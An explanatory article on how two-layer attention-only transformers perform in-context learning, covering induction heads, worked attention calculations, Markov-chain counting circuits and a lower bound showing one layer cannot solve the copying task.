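# In-context learning in two-layer attention models: what they show about the mechanism

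## What is in-context learning, and why study it in a two-layer model?

In-context learning is a trained neural network's ability to pick up a pattern from its input and use it without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. It became widely known through large language models, programs that predict how a text continues. Almost all of these are transformers, networks in which each position in a text can use information from earlier positions. The largest have hundreds of billions of weights or more, too many for anyone to see how the ability works by reading them. Researchers therefore also study it in transformers with only two layers, which are small enough to analyze completely.

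Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and an unfamiliar word is usually split into several. If the invented word "glorvane" is split into "glor" and "vane", a capable model will continue the prompt "Marta planted a glorvane by the gate in March. By June the glor" with "vane". The model cannot have learned this from its training text, because the word is invented, and in ordinary English "ious" would be a better guess after "glor". It got "vane" from the first sentence of the prompt. In a new prompt without that sentence, the model goes back to predicting "ious", because its weights never changed. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reports the same behavior in a two-layer model reading the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where the name Dursley, split into several tokens, recurs.

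### Two senses of the term

Researchers use "in-context learning" in two ways, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, took care to separate.

In the broad sense, in-context learning means that prediction improves as the context grows. Prediction error is usually measured by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is near zero when the model confidently predicts the right token, and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that later tokens in a document are easier to predict, with the loss of a model of fixed size falling roughly as a power law in the token's position. Olsson and colleagues summarized this improvement as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many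 texts. The more negative the number, the more the model gains from the extra context. They acknowledge that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary, though other choices led them to the same conclusions, and that the score combines everything a long context can help with, from the topic to the spelling of a name.

In the narrower sense, in-context learning means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, which is known as few-shot learning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made it widely known with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. The prompts typically contained 10 to 100 worked examples, followed by a new case for the model to complete. A short prompt might pair "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then end with "goodbye".

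It is unclear how much a model learns from the examples in its prompt. Two word pairs cannot teach a model French; at most they indicate that it should answer in French. Brown and colleagues described a spectrum from learning a task from the prompt to recognizing one learned in training. A model seems to learn how to use a nonsense word from a single definition in the prompt, but its ability to translate must come from training. Brown and colleagues could not say where most tasks fall on the spectrum.

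*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) covers both senses with one definition, under which some kind of in-context learning occurs wherever earlier input allows better predictions than the current input and the time step alone. Few-shot learning is then a fairly narrow special case. A memory task, in which a network receives a vector (a list of numbers) and must reproduce it after a delay, is at the simple end. The network can do this even for vectors that were absent from its training. The glorvane prompt is near that end too. This wide definition suits the study of small models, which can complete "glor" but can't translate French. It leaves open whether the simple cases and the impressive ones share a mechanism.

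Both senses contrast with in-weights learning, or memorisation, which is slow, needs many examples, and stores what is learned in the weights during training. The term is used by Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. For example, a model that has learned in its weights that "Obama" often follows "Barack" can use this without an earlier mention in the prompt. The two kinds of learning are not always separate. The transformers in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) ended their training with a hybrid. They had memorised each item's label, but could produce it only when that label also appeared somewhere in the context, no matter which item it followed there.

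### Inside a two-layer attention-only transformer

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. Many designs add a second vector that encodes the token's position. After this step, the vector at each position is called the residual stream, and each block reads from it and adds its output to it. Later blocks can use what an earlier block added unless one of them cancels it.

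Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get three vectors. The query describes what would be relevant to this position, the key describes what this position offers to others, and the value is the content to pass on. The head scores the current position and each earlier one by taking the dot product of its key with the current position's query. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. A causal mask gives later positions no weight, which prevents the model from using the answer it has to predict. Finally, the head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the residual stream.

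For a sequence of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_L$, a transformer with two attention layers of one head each, and nothing else, computes the following. The first line sets up the residual stream $x_i$ at position $i$ from the embedding $e(t_i)$ and a position vector $p_i$:

$$x_i^{(0)} = e(t_i) + p_i$$

Each layer $\ell = 1, 2$ then computes scores $s_{ij}$, attention weights $a_{ij}$ and an update:

$$s_{ij}^{(\ell)} = \big(W_Q^{(\ell)} x_i^{(\ell-1)}\big)\cdot\big(W_K^{(\ell)} x_j^{(\ell-1)}\big), \qquad a_{ij}^{(\ell)} = \frac{\exp s_{ij}^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{k\le i}\exp s_{ik}^{(\ell)}} \quad (j \le i)$$

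$$x_i^{(\ell)} = x_i^{(\ell-1)} + W_O^{(\ell)} W_V^{(\ell)} \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^{(\ell)}\, x_j^{(\ell-1)}$$

A last matrix converts the result into one number per possible next token, the logits $z_i$, and another softmax converts these into probabilities:

$$z_i = W_U\, x_i^{(2)}, \qquad P_i(v) = \frac{\exp z_i(v)}{\sum_u \exp z_i(u)}$$

Training adjusts the embeddings and matrices, step by step, to reduce the average loss:

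$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=1}^{L-1}\log P_i(t_{i+1})$$

Many versions also divide the scores by a constant, which the matrices can absorb, and some put positional information directly into the scores instead of adding $p_i$ at the start.

Only the sum over $j$ moves information between positions. The attention weights determine which positions the information comes from, while the product $W_O W_V$ determines what arrives. Elhage and colleagues point out that with the attention weights fixed, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens, which makes the model far easier to analyse than most neural networks. The induction circuit, the copying mechanism behind the glorvane completion in small models, depends on the second layer reading a residual stream that the first layer has already changed.

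A standard transformer also has a feed-forward block, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), after each attention layer. The block works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result back to the residual stream. Attention-only transformers omit these blocks.

### Two artificial tasks

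It is hard to tell whether a model trained on ordinary text worked something out from its context or had seen it in training. Brown and colleagues tried to remove passages that overlapped with their tests from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They instead estimated the effect on its results, which they judged small for most tests. With artificial data, the experimenter generates every training sequence and so can build test sequences that the model cannot have memorised. Two tasks that use such data have become standard.

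In the item-label task, the context lists $N$ items, each followed by its label, and ends with a queried item whose label the model must give:

> fern 3, lamp 1, coat 5, lamp → **1**

The words stand in for the images or vectors used in experiments. Chan and colleagues used images of handwritten characters from 1,623 classes, with eight image-label pairs in each context. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, gave each of $K$ classes a random vector and used slightly noisy copies of it in place of the images. In both studies a class keeps its label throughout training, so when the query's class appears in the context, the model can answer correctly either by copying the label from the context or by recalling it from training.

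Special test sequences show whether a model is using its context or its weights. The model can only get the answer from the context if the classes are new and the experimenter assigns labels at random, and only from its weights if the queried class is missing from the context. Reddy adds a test in which the two disagree. If lamps always had label 1 in training but the test context gives a lamp label 5, a model that answers 5 is using the context and one that answers 1 is using its weights. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) likewise fixes $K$ item-label pairs before training and uses new pairs for the test. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, draw new items and labels for every sequence, so the model can't answer from memorized pairs even during training.

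The Markov-chain task is closer to running text, since there is no division into questions and answers. A Markov chain is a random process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one, through a table of transition probabilities. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, draw a new random table for every sequence, usually with two or three symbols, and train the model to predict each next symbol. A sequence might run:

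> a b a b b a b a a b a → **?**

The last symbol is "a". Earlier in the sequence "a" has had a successor five times, and four of those times it was "b". With $m$ possible symbols, $n_i$ earlier transitions out of symbol $i$ and $n_{ij}$ of them leading to $j$, the best estimate when all tables are equally likely beforehand is

$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + m}$$

Leaving aside a small correction for what the first symbol reveals, the next symbol here is likely to be "b", with probability 5/7. A model that only counted letters would slightly favour "a", which occurs six times out of eleven. Because the ideal answer has a formula, we can measure how far a model's predictions are from it and how close they are to those of various inferior strategies.

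Memorising tables is useless when the table is new each time. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, make it useful by drawing $K$ tables before training and reusing them. The model can then use the context to identify which of the $K$ chains it is seeing and recall the rest of that table from its weights. This works from a shorter sequence than counting does but fails on chains outside the training set, so researchers can detect it by testing the model on such chains. The setup lets them study the doubt about GPT-3 under controlled conditions, by checking whether a model uses the context to work out a new task, as counting does, or only to recognise a task it already knows.

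### The case for small models, and its price

Elhage and colleagues started this line of work in December 2021. They wanted to reverse-engineer language models but found the large ones too complicated, so they began with transformers that had no attention layers, then moved to one layer and then two. They trained these models on ordinary text, and most had twelve heads per layer. Reddy, Edelman and colleagues, and Muşat and colleagues used even smaller models, with one head per layer, and trained them on artificial sequences.

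Shrinking the vocabulary matters as much as shrinking the network. With about 50,000 tokens, a table of how each token affects the prediction of every other has some 2.5 billion entries, as Elhage and colleagues found even for a one-layer model. Muşat and colleagues used 32 tokens and 32 positions. They multiplied out the trained matrices to get a few tables, with rows and columns for tokens and positions, that give the attention scores and the output for any possible input.

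Small models also take little compute to retrain. Reddy ran every experiment six times from different random starting points, so a reader can tell consistent results from chance ones. Researchers can also remove a head, or change the data and retrain, to see how the behaviour changes, which is the main reason causal claims are firmer for small models. Olsson and colleagues, who studied models of many sizes, rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational for large ones.

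Two-layer models are also simple enough to prove theorems about. Muşat and colleagues showed that a simplified two-layer model with $28D^2$ weights, where $D$ is the length of an item's vector, moves along only 19 directions during training, however large $D$ is. Their theorem assumes that all weights start at zero and that each training step uses the entire data distribution, which no real training run does, so they also checked by experiment that ordinary training produces the predicted structure. Theorists still use the model, and *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) applies it to the competition between in-context and in-weights learning.

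These simplified models leave out much of a real transformer. Feed-forward blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues called leaving them out a major weakness of their work. They also set aside layer normalisation, a rescaling step that real models apply throughout. Leaving out the feed-forward blocks probably biases the comparison between learning and memorising. Reddy had to put a three-layer feed-forward classifier on top of the two attention layers before the network could memorise all the labels, and Gibson and colleagues found that the circuit for recalling a known chain from its transitions needs feed-forward blocks as well as attention.

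Language models also differ from two-layer models in scale and subject matter. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and language models adapt to instructions, role-play and explanations, which look little like "fern 3, lamp 1". Even when the tasks are similar, the computation can be split among heads quite differently. In the item-label task, one first-layer head is enough to mark each label with the item before it. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traces how a language model classifies sentences from a few labelled examples, and finds that about twenty heads in the middle layers share the corresponding step of reading a sentence and writing its class into the label token.

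## How does a two-layer attention model copy a pattern from its context?

When a two-layer model completes "glor" with "vane", it finds the earlier "glor" and copies the token that came after it. If token B follows token A early in the sequence and A appears again at the end, the model predicts B. It does this with two attention heads, one in each layer.

At first, nothing at B's position shows that A came before it. A head scores each position by the contents of its residual stream, and B's position starts with only B's embedding and some information about where it is. The last A could match the earlier A directly, but copying from that position, one before B, would give A again. The model solves this problem in four steps.

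1. In layer 1, the previous-token head at each position attends to the position just before it and copies that token's identity. B's position now holds B together with a record that A came before it. The record lies in different directions of the residual stream from B's own embedding, so layer 2 can tell them apart.
2. In layer 2, the induction head at the last A forms its query from the current token and its keys from the identities that layer 1 copied. The dot product is large wherever the copied identity is A, which is at B's position.
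3. The induction head copies the token it finds there, B, into the residual stream of the last A.
4. The readout matrix $W_U$ turns this copy into a high logit for B.

Step 2 uses the result of step 1, so the two heads cannot be in the same layer. The circuit does not depend on what A and B are. Elhage and colleagues tested this by giving a model a random sequence of tokens repeated three times. Knowing which tokens usually go together does not help with such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current one. If the current token has not appeared before, these heads attend to a special token at the start of the text and add almost nothing to the prediction.

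### Where attention goes and what it carries

Elhage and colleagues describe each head as two separate circuits. The query-key circuit determines where the head attends, and its scores depend on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through the product $W_Q^\top W_K$. The output-value circuit, $W_O W_V$, determines how an attended token changes the prediction. Including the embeddings and the readout turns the output-value circuit into a table with a row and a column for every token. In an induction head, the large entries of this table should lie on the diagonal, because attending to B has to raise the logit of B.

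The query-key circuit of the induction head is less direct because it runs through layer 1. The residual stream that layer 2 reads at position $j$ is the sum of what was there at the start and what layer 1 added. Putting this sum into the layer-2 score, on both the query side and the key side, splits the score into several terms. The one that matters for induction takes the current token's own embedding as the query and the output of layer 1 as the key:

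$$e(t_i)^\top \; W_Q^{(2)\top} W_K^{(2)} \, W_O^{(1)} W_V^{(1)} \; \sum_{k \le j} a^{(1)}_{jk}\, e(t_k)$$

If the layer-1 head attends only to the previous token, the sum on the right is $e(t_{j-1})$. The term then compares the current token $t_i$ with the token before position $j$. If the matrices in the middle give a high score to a token paired with itself and a low score to any other pair, attention goes to the positions right after earlier copies of the current token. Elhage and colleagues call this shift of the keys by one token the central trick of induction heads.

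Composition means that a later head depends on the output of an earlier one. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines three forms. In query composition and key composition, the earlier head affects where the later head attends, and in value composition it affects what the later head moves. The induction circuit uses key composition because layer 1 affects the key at B's position, which is matched against the query from the last A. That query can come directly from the embedding of A, and the content to copy directly from the embedding of B.

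A model could in principle also do this through the queries. A layer-1 head could find the earlier A and copy its position vector to the last A. A layer-2 head could then use that vector in its query to attend to the position just after the earlier A. Elhage and colleagues mention a second algorithm for models that keep position vectors in the residual stream, but their own models did not do this.

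*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* tests this account on a model trained on ordinary text by checking whether the query-key and output-value tables favour identical tokens. The tables are too big to inspect entry by entry, so the paper examines their eigenvalues. An eigenvector of such a table is a weighted group of tokens, and a positive eigenvalue means that the group raises its own score. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both tables. This is good evidence of copying, but only on average, since a head whose output-value table has all positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some tokens it attends to.

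The four steps are a simplification even for a small language model. Elhage and colleagues first found significant composition with only one layer-1 head, the previous-token head. After they corrected a bug in their software, that head appeared as important as before, but two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Some other two-layer models seem to use such a head to match more than one preceding token. The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests a simple account of induction heads in a two-layer attention-only language model. Causal scrubbing replaces activity inside the network with activity from other inputs wherever a proposed explanation implies that the change should not matter, then measures how much of the behaviour survives. The post uses this method to validate claims about which parts of the model are important, but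 does not reach a fully specific explanation.

### A worked example

The circuit is easiest to check on a short sequence, S A B C A, where S is a start token. In this example, the vectors for different tokens are orthogonal and have length one. In layer 1, every position gives a score of delta = 3 to the position before it and 0 to all others, including itself. In layer 2, the last A gives each position a score of beta = 5 times the amount of A that layer 1 wrote there.

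At position 3, which holds B, the layer-1 head can attend to S, A and B. Their scores are 0, 3 and 0, so A receives $e^3/(e^3+2) = 20.09/22.09 = 0.909$ of the attention, and this is the amount of A written there. The layer-2 score is then $5 \times 0.909 = 4.55$. The same arithmetic at the other positions gives:

| Position | Amount of A written by layer 1 | Layer-2 score | Exponential of the score | Attention from the last A |
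|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (S) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 2 (A) | $1/(e^3+1) = 0.047$ | 0.24 | 1.27 | 0.01 |
| 3 (B) | $e^3/(e^3+2) = 0.909$ | 4.55 | 94.37 | **0.95** |
| 4 (C) | $1/(e^3+3) = 0.043$ | 0.22 | 1.24 | 0.01 |
| 5 (A) | $2/(e^3+4) = 0.083$ | 0.42 | 1.51 | 0.02 |

The exponentials add up to 99.39, so B's share is 94.37/99.39, or about 0.95. Position 5 has a 2 in the numerator because A appears at two of the positions it can attend to, including position 5 itself.

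If delta is 0 and beta stays at 5, layer 1 no longer favours the previous token, so each position receives a plain average of everything up to and including itself. The amounts of A at the five positions are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and the layer-2 scores are 0, 2.5, 1.67, 1.25 and 2. Their exponentials are 1, 12.18, 5.29, 3.49 and 7.39, which add up to 29.36. B gets 5.29/29.36, or about 0.18, of the attention, and the earlier A gets the largest share, 0.41.

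If delta is 3 and beta is 0, layer 1 still works as intended, but layer 2 doesn't use its output. All five scores are therefore 0, and B gets 1/5, or 0.20.

So neither half works alone. Matching without a previous-token head is slightly worse for B than no matching at all, because in a plain average, A's own position has the largest share of A.

The readout makes the difference larger. Suppose S, A, B and C are the only tokens, each token's logit is w times the total attention its positions receive, and w = 5. With both halves in place, the model predicts B with probability 0.97. With delta at 0, it gives B 0.07 and A 0.84. With beta at 0, it gives B 0.17 and A, which occurs twice, 0.48.

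The numbers also depend on the length of the context, since every extra position takes a little attention. Muşat and colleagues derived a formula of the same kind for the item-label task with $N$ pairs. In their version no position attends to itself, and the query always asks for the last pair. The correct label then receives

$$\frac{s}{s + 2N - 1}, \qquad s = \exp\!\left(\text{beta}\cdot\frac{e^{\text{delta}}}{e^{\text{delta}} + 2N - 2}\right)$$

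of the attention. With delta = 3 and beta = 5 this is 0.97 for two pairs but only 0.56 for eight. The loss happens twice, because the previous-token head writes a weaker signal and the induction head then has more positions competing with the right one. Raising both strengths to 6 brings the share for eight pairs back up to 0.96.

### The circuit in trained weights

The strengths in the example are set by hand. Muşat and colleagues studied what ordinary training produces in their attention-only model, which had 32 tokens, 32 positions and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. Each training sequence had 17 tokens, made up of eight item-label pairs and a query, and started at a random place within the 32 positions. They trained the model for 300 steps, each on 512 newly generated sequences, and scored it only on its answer to the query.

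Everything in this model's residual stream comes from 64 vectors, one for each token and one for each position, or from versions of them that a head has copied. This is what made it possible to reduce the weights to tables labelled by tokens and positions. One line of large values stands out in each layer and in the readout:

- In layer 1, the table that compares positions with positions has large values just off its diagonal, so each position attends to the one before it.
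- In layer 2, the table that compares the current token with the tokens copied by layer 1 has large values on its diagonal, so a token attends to places where layer 1 copied the same token.
- In the readout, the table from tokens copied by layer 2 to logits also has large values on its diagonal, so the model predicts the token it copied.

These are the places where delta, beta and w belong. The other entries are small, and Muşat and colleagues attribute part of the noise to the random starting weights and the random choice of training sequences. Because these tables describe the whole model, there is no mechanism outside them. This is much stronger evidence than a picture of the attention on a few sample texts.

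Muşat and colleagues also trained a simplified model whose weights can move along only 19 directions. By the end of training, the weights are much larger along three of these directions, which correspond to delta, beta and w, than along the rest. When they repeated the training with only those three free to change, the circuit formed in much the same way and slightly sooner, so it does not rely on the other 16. Reddy had already described an induction head with three equivalent numbers, but chose them by hand to model the attention scores.

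Deeper networks can learn messier circuits. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* trained deeper attention-only models with one head per layer on a task that requires two such look-ups in a row. It then projected the trained weights onto a small set of meaningful directions and removed the directions that did not matter. Some of the circuits it found use a few "aiding" directions in addition to the necessary ones. A search that only identifies which heads are involved would miss these extra directions.

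### The same matrices as memories

A table with large values on its diagonal can also be read as a list of stored pairs. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, treat the weight matrices of a transformer as associative memories, which return one vector when they receive another. The building block is the outer product $v u^\top$, a matrix made from two vectors. If $u$ has length one, multiplying this matrix by $u$ gives $v$, and multiplying it by any vector orthogonal to $u$ gives zero. A sum of outer products can therefore hold many pairs at once:

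$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top, \qquad v_j^\top W u_i \approx \alpha_{ij}$$

The number $\alpha_{ij}$ is the strength of the association between $u_i$ and $v_j$. The second formula is exact if the $u$ vectors are orthogonal to each other and have length one, and the same is true of the $v$ vectors. Random vectors come close to this when their dimension $d$ is large enough, since the dot product of two of them is typically around $1/\sqrt{d}$. For $d = 128$, the dimension that Bietti and colleagues mostly used, this is about 0.09.

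They simplify the transformer by setting the query matrices to the identity, which leaves the whole comparison to the key matrices. Writing $o(k)$ for the row of $W_U$ that belongs to token $k$, the induction circuit then consists of three sums:

$$W_K^{(1)} = \sum_{t=2}^{L} p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top$$

$$W_K^{(2)} = \sum_{k} e(k)\,\big(W_O^{(1)} W_V^{(1)} e(k)\big)^\top$$

$$W_O^{(2)} = \sum_{k} o(k)\,\big(W_V^{(2)} e(k)\big)^\top$$

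The layer-1 key matrix pairs each position with the one before it. The layer-2 key matrix pairs each token with the version of itself that layer 1 copies. The output matrix pairs each token that layer 2 copies with the vector that raises that token's logit. Each matrix is a sum of its pairs. When the three sums are multiplied out and labelled by tokens and positions, they give the off-diagonal line and the two diagonals that Muşat and colleagues found. A model scales these three patterns by the factors delta, beta and w.

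Bietti and colleagues trained the three matrices above and left $W_V^{(1)}$, $W_O^{(1)}$ and $W_V^{(2)}$ at their random starting values. A large random matrix maps the embedding of A to a vector almost orthogonal to the original. This is enough to mark A as "the token before" instead of "the token here", so layer 1 has to learn where to attend but not how to copy. At B's position, the residual stream is then the sum of B's embedding, a position vector and the altered embedding of A. The layer-2 key matrix acts on each part separately. It stores an association only for the altered embedding of A, so the other parts add a little noise.

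This linearity also limits what the memory can store. Its response to the sum of two vectors is always the sum of its responses to each, so it cannot store a special answer for a particular combination. A model needs something nonlinear for that, such as a feed-forward block.

If we see the layer-2 matrix as a list, the list may be incomplete, and in one experiment by Bietti and colleagues it was. They trained a standard two-layer transformer on sequences of characters that followed the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare, except after a few trigger characters. Within a sequence, each trigger was always followed by the same output character, which was drawn afresh for each sequence. When the triggers were the same throughout training, the model predicted over 99% of the outputs correctly after a trigger's first occurrence, but its induction head responded only to those triggers. When the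 triggers varied between sequences, accuracy was 95% and the head responded to every repeated token. A model that copies from its context may therefore have memorised which tokens to copy after, and whether it generalises to all tokens depends on its training data.

The same kind of sum can store ordinary statistics. In the simplified model, a linear feed-forward layer can hold the logarithm of each letter-pair probability as the strength of an association. The residual stream adds this layer's prediction to the induction head's. When triggers vary, the model's output often follows the induction head, but it tends to follow the ordinary statistics if the copied character is already one of their top predictions. To test whether training produces these memories, Bietti and colleagues checked whether each matrix gives the highest score to the right partner for each pair it should store. The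 matrices learned most of the expected pairs. Late in training, though, the output matrix and the feed-forward layer drifted slightly from the ideal sums, perhaps because the feed-forward layer had begun to use the induction head's output as well.

### From copying to counting

In the Markov-chain task, the same symbol can have different successors, so copying a single one is not enough. The same circuit can handle this because softmax divides attention equally between positions that match equally well, so the head copies an average of the successors.

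Edelman and colleagues wrote out weights that copy a pattern from the context. With $m$ symbols, their residual stream has three slots of $m$ numbers each. The first slot holds the current symbol as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the place for that symbol and 0 everywhere else. Layer 1 gives a score of delta to the previous position and 0 to the others, and copies the previous symbol into the second slot. Layer 2 compares the current symbol with the second slot of every position, gives a score of beta for a match and 0 otherwise, and copies the symbols at the matching positions into the third slot. The model's prediction comes from the third slot.

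Now let delta and beta grow without limit. Layer 1 attends only to the previous position, and layer 2 attends only to positions that come right after an earlier copy of the current symbol $i$. There are $n_i$ of these, so each receives $1/n_i$ of the attention. The number in the third slot for symbol $j$ is

$$\sum_{s\,:\,t_{s-1} = i} \frac{1}{n_i}\,\mathbf{1}[t_s = j] = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[t_s = j]$ is 1 if position $s$ holds $j$ and 0 otherwise. This is the observed frequency with which $j$ has followed $i$. A head that works in this way is a statistical induction head.

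In the sequence "a b a b b a b a a b a", the last "a" attends to positions 2, 4, 7, 9 and 10, with a weight of 1/5 each. Four of these positions hold "b", so the output is 0.8 for "b" and 0.2 for "a". Nothing comes before position 1, so the layer-1 head can only copy that position's own symbol, which would create a false match. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, block this match with a large negative score.

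The third slot holds probabilities, but the final softmax takes logits, which behave like logarithms of probabilities. Edelman and colleagues point out that multiplying the slot by a constant $w$ and adding another constant gives an approximation, and that in practice this can come close to the best possible loss. With two symbols, turning frequencies of 0.8 and 0.2 into the same probabilities requires $w = \ln 4 / 0.6 = 2.31$. Frequencies of 0.6 and 0.4 require 2.03, and 0.9 and 0.1 require 2.75. No single value is right for every case, but an intermediate value is close unless the frequencies are extreme.

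The trained models of Edelman and colleagues had attention patterns that matched this construction. Gibson and colleagues found the same steps in a two-layer model that also had feed-forward blocks and was trained on chains with ten symbols. They replaced the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average over many sequences and measured how much the prediction changed. The queries, keys and values of the layer-2 head passed mainly through the first feed-forward block, which an induction head does not need. So a model with more parts can use the same algorithm even if its weights are less simple than those of Muşat and colleagues.

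The construction also extends to chains in which the next symbol depends on the last $k$ symbols, not just one. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) gives weights for a two-layer model that handles any $k$. Its layer-2 head spreads attention equally over all earlier places where the same $k$ symbols occurred, so it outputs how often each symbol followed them. D'Angelo and colleagues use $k$ heads in layer 1, each copying from a different distance, and one head in layer 2 that adds up the matches.

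Pure counting isn't the best strategy, however. For the sequence above, the best estimate for "b" is 5/7, or about 0.71, and counting gives 0.8. Counting also gives a probability of zero to any successor that has not appeared yet, which is a serious mistake after only a few observations. D'Angelo and colleagues show that the circuit can correct for this, and that earlier analyses missed it because they assumed unlimited attention strength. If layer 1 is exact but beta is finite, positions that do not match still get some attention. Let $r_j$ be the number of such positions that hold symbol $j$, and $r$ their total number, leaving out position 1. The output is

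$$\frac{e^{\text{beta}}\, n_{ij} + r_j}{e^{\text{beta}}\, n_i + r}$$

In the example, one of the five non-matching positions holds "b". With beta = 5 the output for "b" is 0.80, almost the same as pure counting. With beta = 2 it is 0.73, close to the best estimate, and with beta = 0 it is 0.50, the plain frequency of "b" in positions 2 to 11. A finite beta mixes the frequencies after the current symbol with the overall ones, and the frequencies after the current symbol get more weight when there are more matching positions. Statisticians have long used similar mixtures in language models that count short runs of words.

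A start token gives the circuit another way to make the correction. If its vector contains an equal amount of every symbol and its score doesn't depend on the current symbol, it acts like a fixed number of imaginary observations. If beta is also very large and the start token gets as much attention as $m$ matches, the output becomes $(n_{ij}+1)/(n_i+m)$, which is the formula for the best estimate. In the example, the start token counts as two matches and adds one imaginary "a" and one imaginary "b", so the result is 5/7.

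D'Angelo and colleagues then trained models on chains with five possible symbols, where each symbol depends on the previous two. The models included standard transformers with feed-forward blocks and layer normalisation. Without a start token, the models spread some attention over positions where only one of the last two symbols matched. When given a start token, they attended to it and to exact matches, and their predictions were close to the best possible at every sequence length tested.

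In another version of the task, runs of symbols that ended in the same symbol tended to have similar successors, so partial matches helped predict the next symbol. The trained models kept using partial matches even with a start token, and gave more weight to a match on the most recent symbol than to one on the symbol before it. A hand-built circuit with two adjustable numbers, the matching strengths for the two symbols, predicted as well as the fully trained transformers. The optimal matching strengths are still unknown for both versions of the task.

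## Why are two layers needed?

The induction head relies on the record of A that the previous-token head writes at B's position. Heads in a one-layer model can't use such a record because they all read the residual stream at the same time. Muşat and colleagues point out that B and the last A then share no information, so the query has nothing to match.

A small case makes this exact. Suppose an item-label context has two pairs, made from the items "fern" and "lamp" and the labels 1 and 3, and the query is always "lamp". There are four possible sequences:

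| Sequence | Correct label |
|---|---|
| fern 3, lamp 1, lamp | 1 |
| lamp 1, fern 3, lamp | 1 |
| fern 1, lamp 3, lamp | 3 |
| lamp 3, fern 1, lamp | 3 |

In an attention-only model with one layer and one head, the logit for 1 minus the logit for 3 must be positive for the first two sequences and negative for the last two. Multiplying this difference by the sum of exponentials in the softmax keeps its sign and turns it into a sum with one term per position. Each term depends only on the position and the token there, so the sum splits into a part set by the order of the items and a part set by the order of the labels. The first two sequences together contain each item order once and each label order once, and so do the last two. The two pairs must therefore have the same total, which is impossible because the first pair's total must be positive and the last pair's must be negative.

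This limitation holds for any embedding size or attention strength. A second head or a feed-forward block can remove it, because either lets the order of the items change the effect of the labels. To rule out one-layer models in general, we have to determine how much information one layer can carry as the context grows.

### The one-layer lower bound

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, used a two-player game to explain why two layers are needed. Alice has a string of $q$ bits, $f_1, \dots, f_q$, and Bob has a number $i^*$. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must name the bit $f_{i^*}$. Alice doesn't know which bit Bob wants, so the message needs at least $q$ bits. With fewer, two different strings would lead to the same message, and Bob would sometimes be wrong about a bit where they differ.

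The proof turns this game into a copying task. The two players write a sequence of length $L = 2q + 1$:

$$e_1\, f_1\, e_2\, f_2 \dots e_q\, f_q\; ?$$

Alice fills in the bits $f_i$. Bob fills in the $e_i$, with "?" just before the bit he wants and 0 everywhere else. The token after the earlier "?" is then that bit, so a model that can copy it lets them win the game.

With a one-layer model, Alice can compute half of each head's output alone. At the last position, the score and value of any earlier position depend only on the token there, its place, and the final "?", which both players know. The output of a head is

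$$\frac{S_{\text{Alice}} + S_{\text{Bob}}}{Z_{\text{Alice}} + Z_{\text{Bob}}}$$

where each $Z$ is a sum of exponentials of scores and each $S$ is the same sum with every term multiplied by its value vector. For each head, Alice sends the average $S_{\text{Alice}}/Z_{\text{Alice}}$ and the logarithm of $Z_{\text{Alice}}$, and Bob works out the rest. If the model has $h$ heads, embedding dimension $d$ and $p$ bits of precision, the message takes at most $C\,h\,d\,p$ bits for some constant $C$. Since it needs at least $q$ bits,

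$$h\,d\,p \;\ge\; \frac{q}{C} = \frac{L-1}{2C}$$

Two layers can do the same task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension and a precision that grows only as $\log L$, if there are at most $L$ different tokens. Doubling the context doubles the size a one-layer model needs, but adds only a constant to the size that is enough for two layers. The one-layer proof does not extend to a second layer because its inputs at Alice's positions may already contain information from Bob's.

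The theorem holds for any positional encoding and any function that turns the heads' outputs into a prediction, so even a huge feed-forward block after the attention would not help a one-layer model. But it applies only to models that are right on every sequence, and it describes how the required model size grows with sequence length. At short lengths it rules out very little. Muşat and colleagues used a residual stream of 2,048 numbers for sequences of 17 tokens, and the bound would not rule out a one-layer model of that width.

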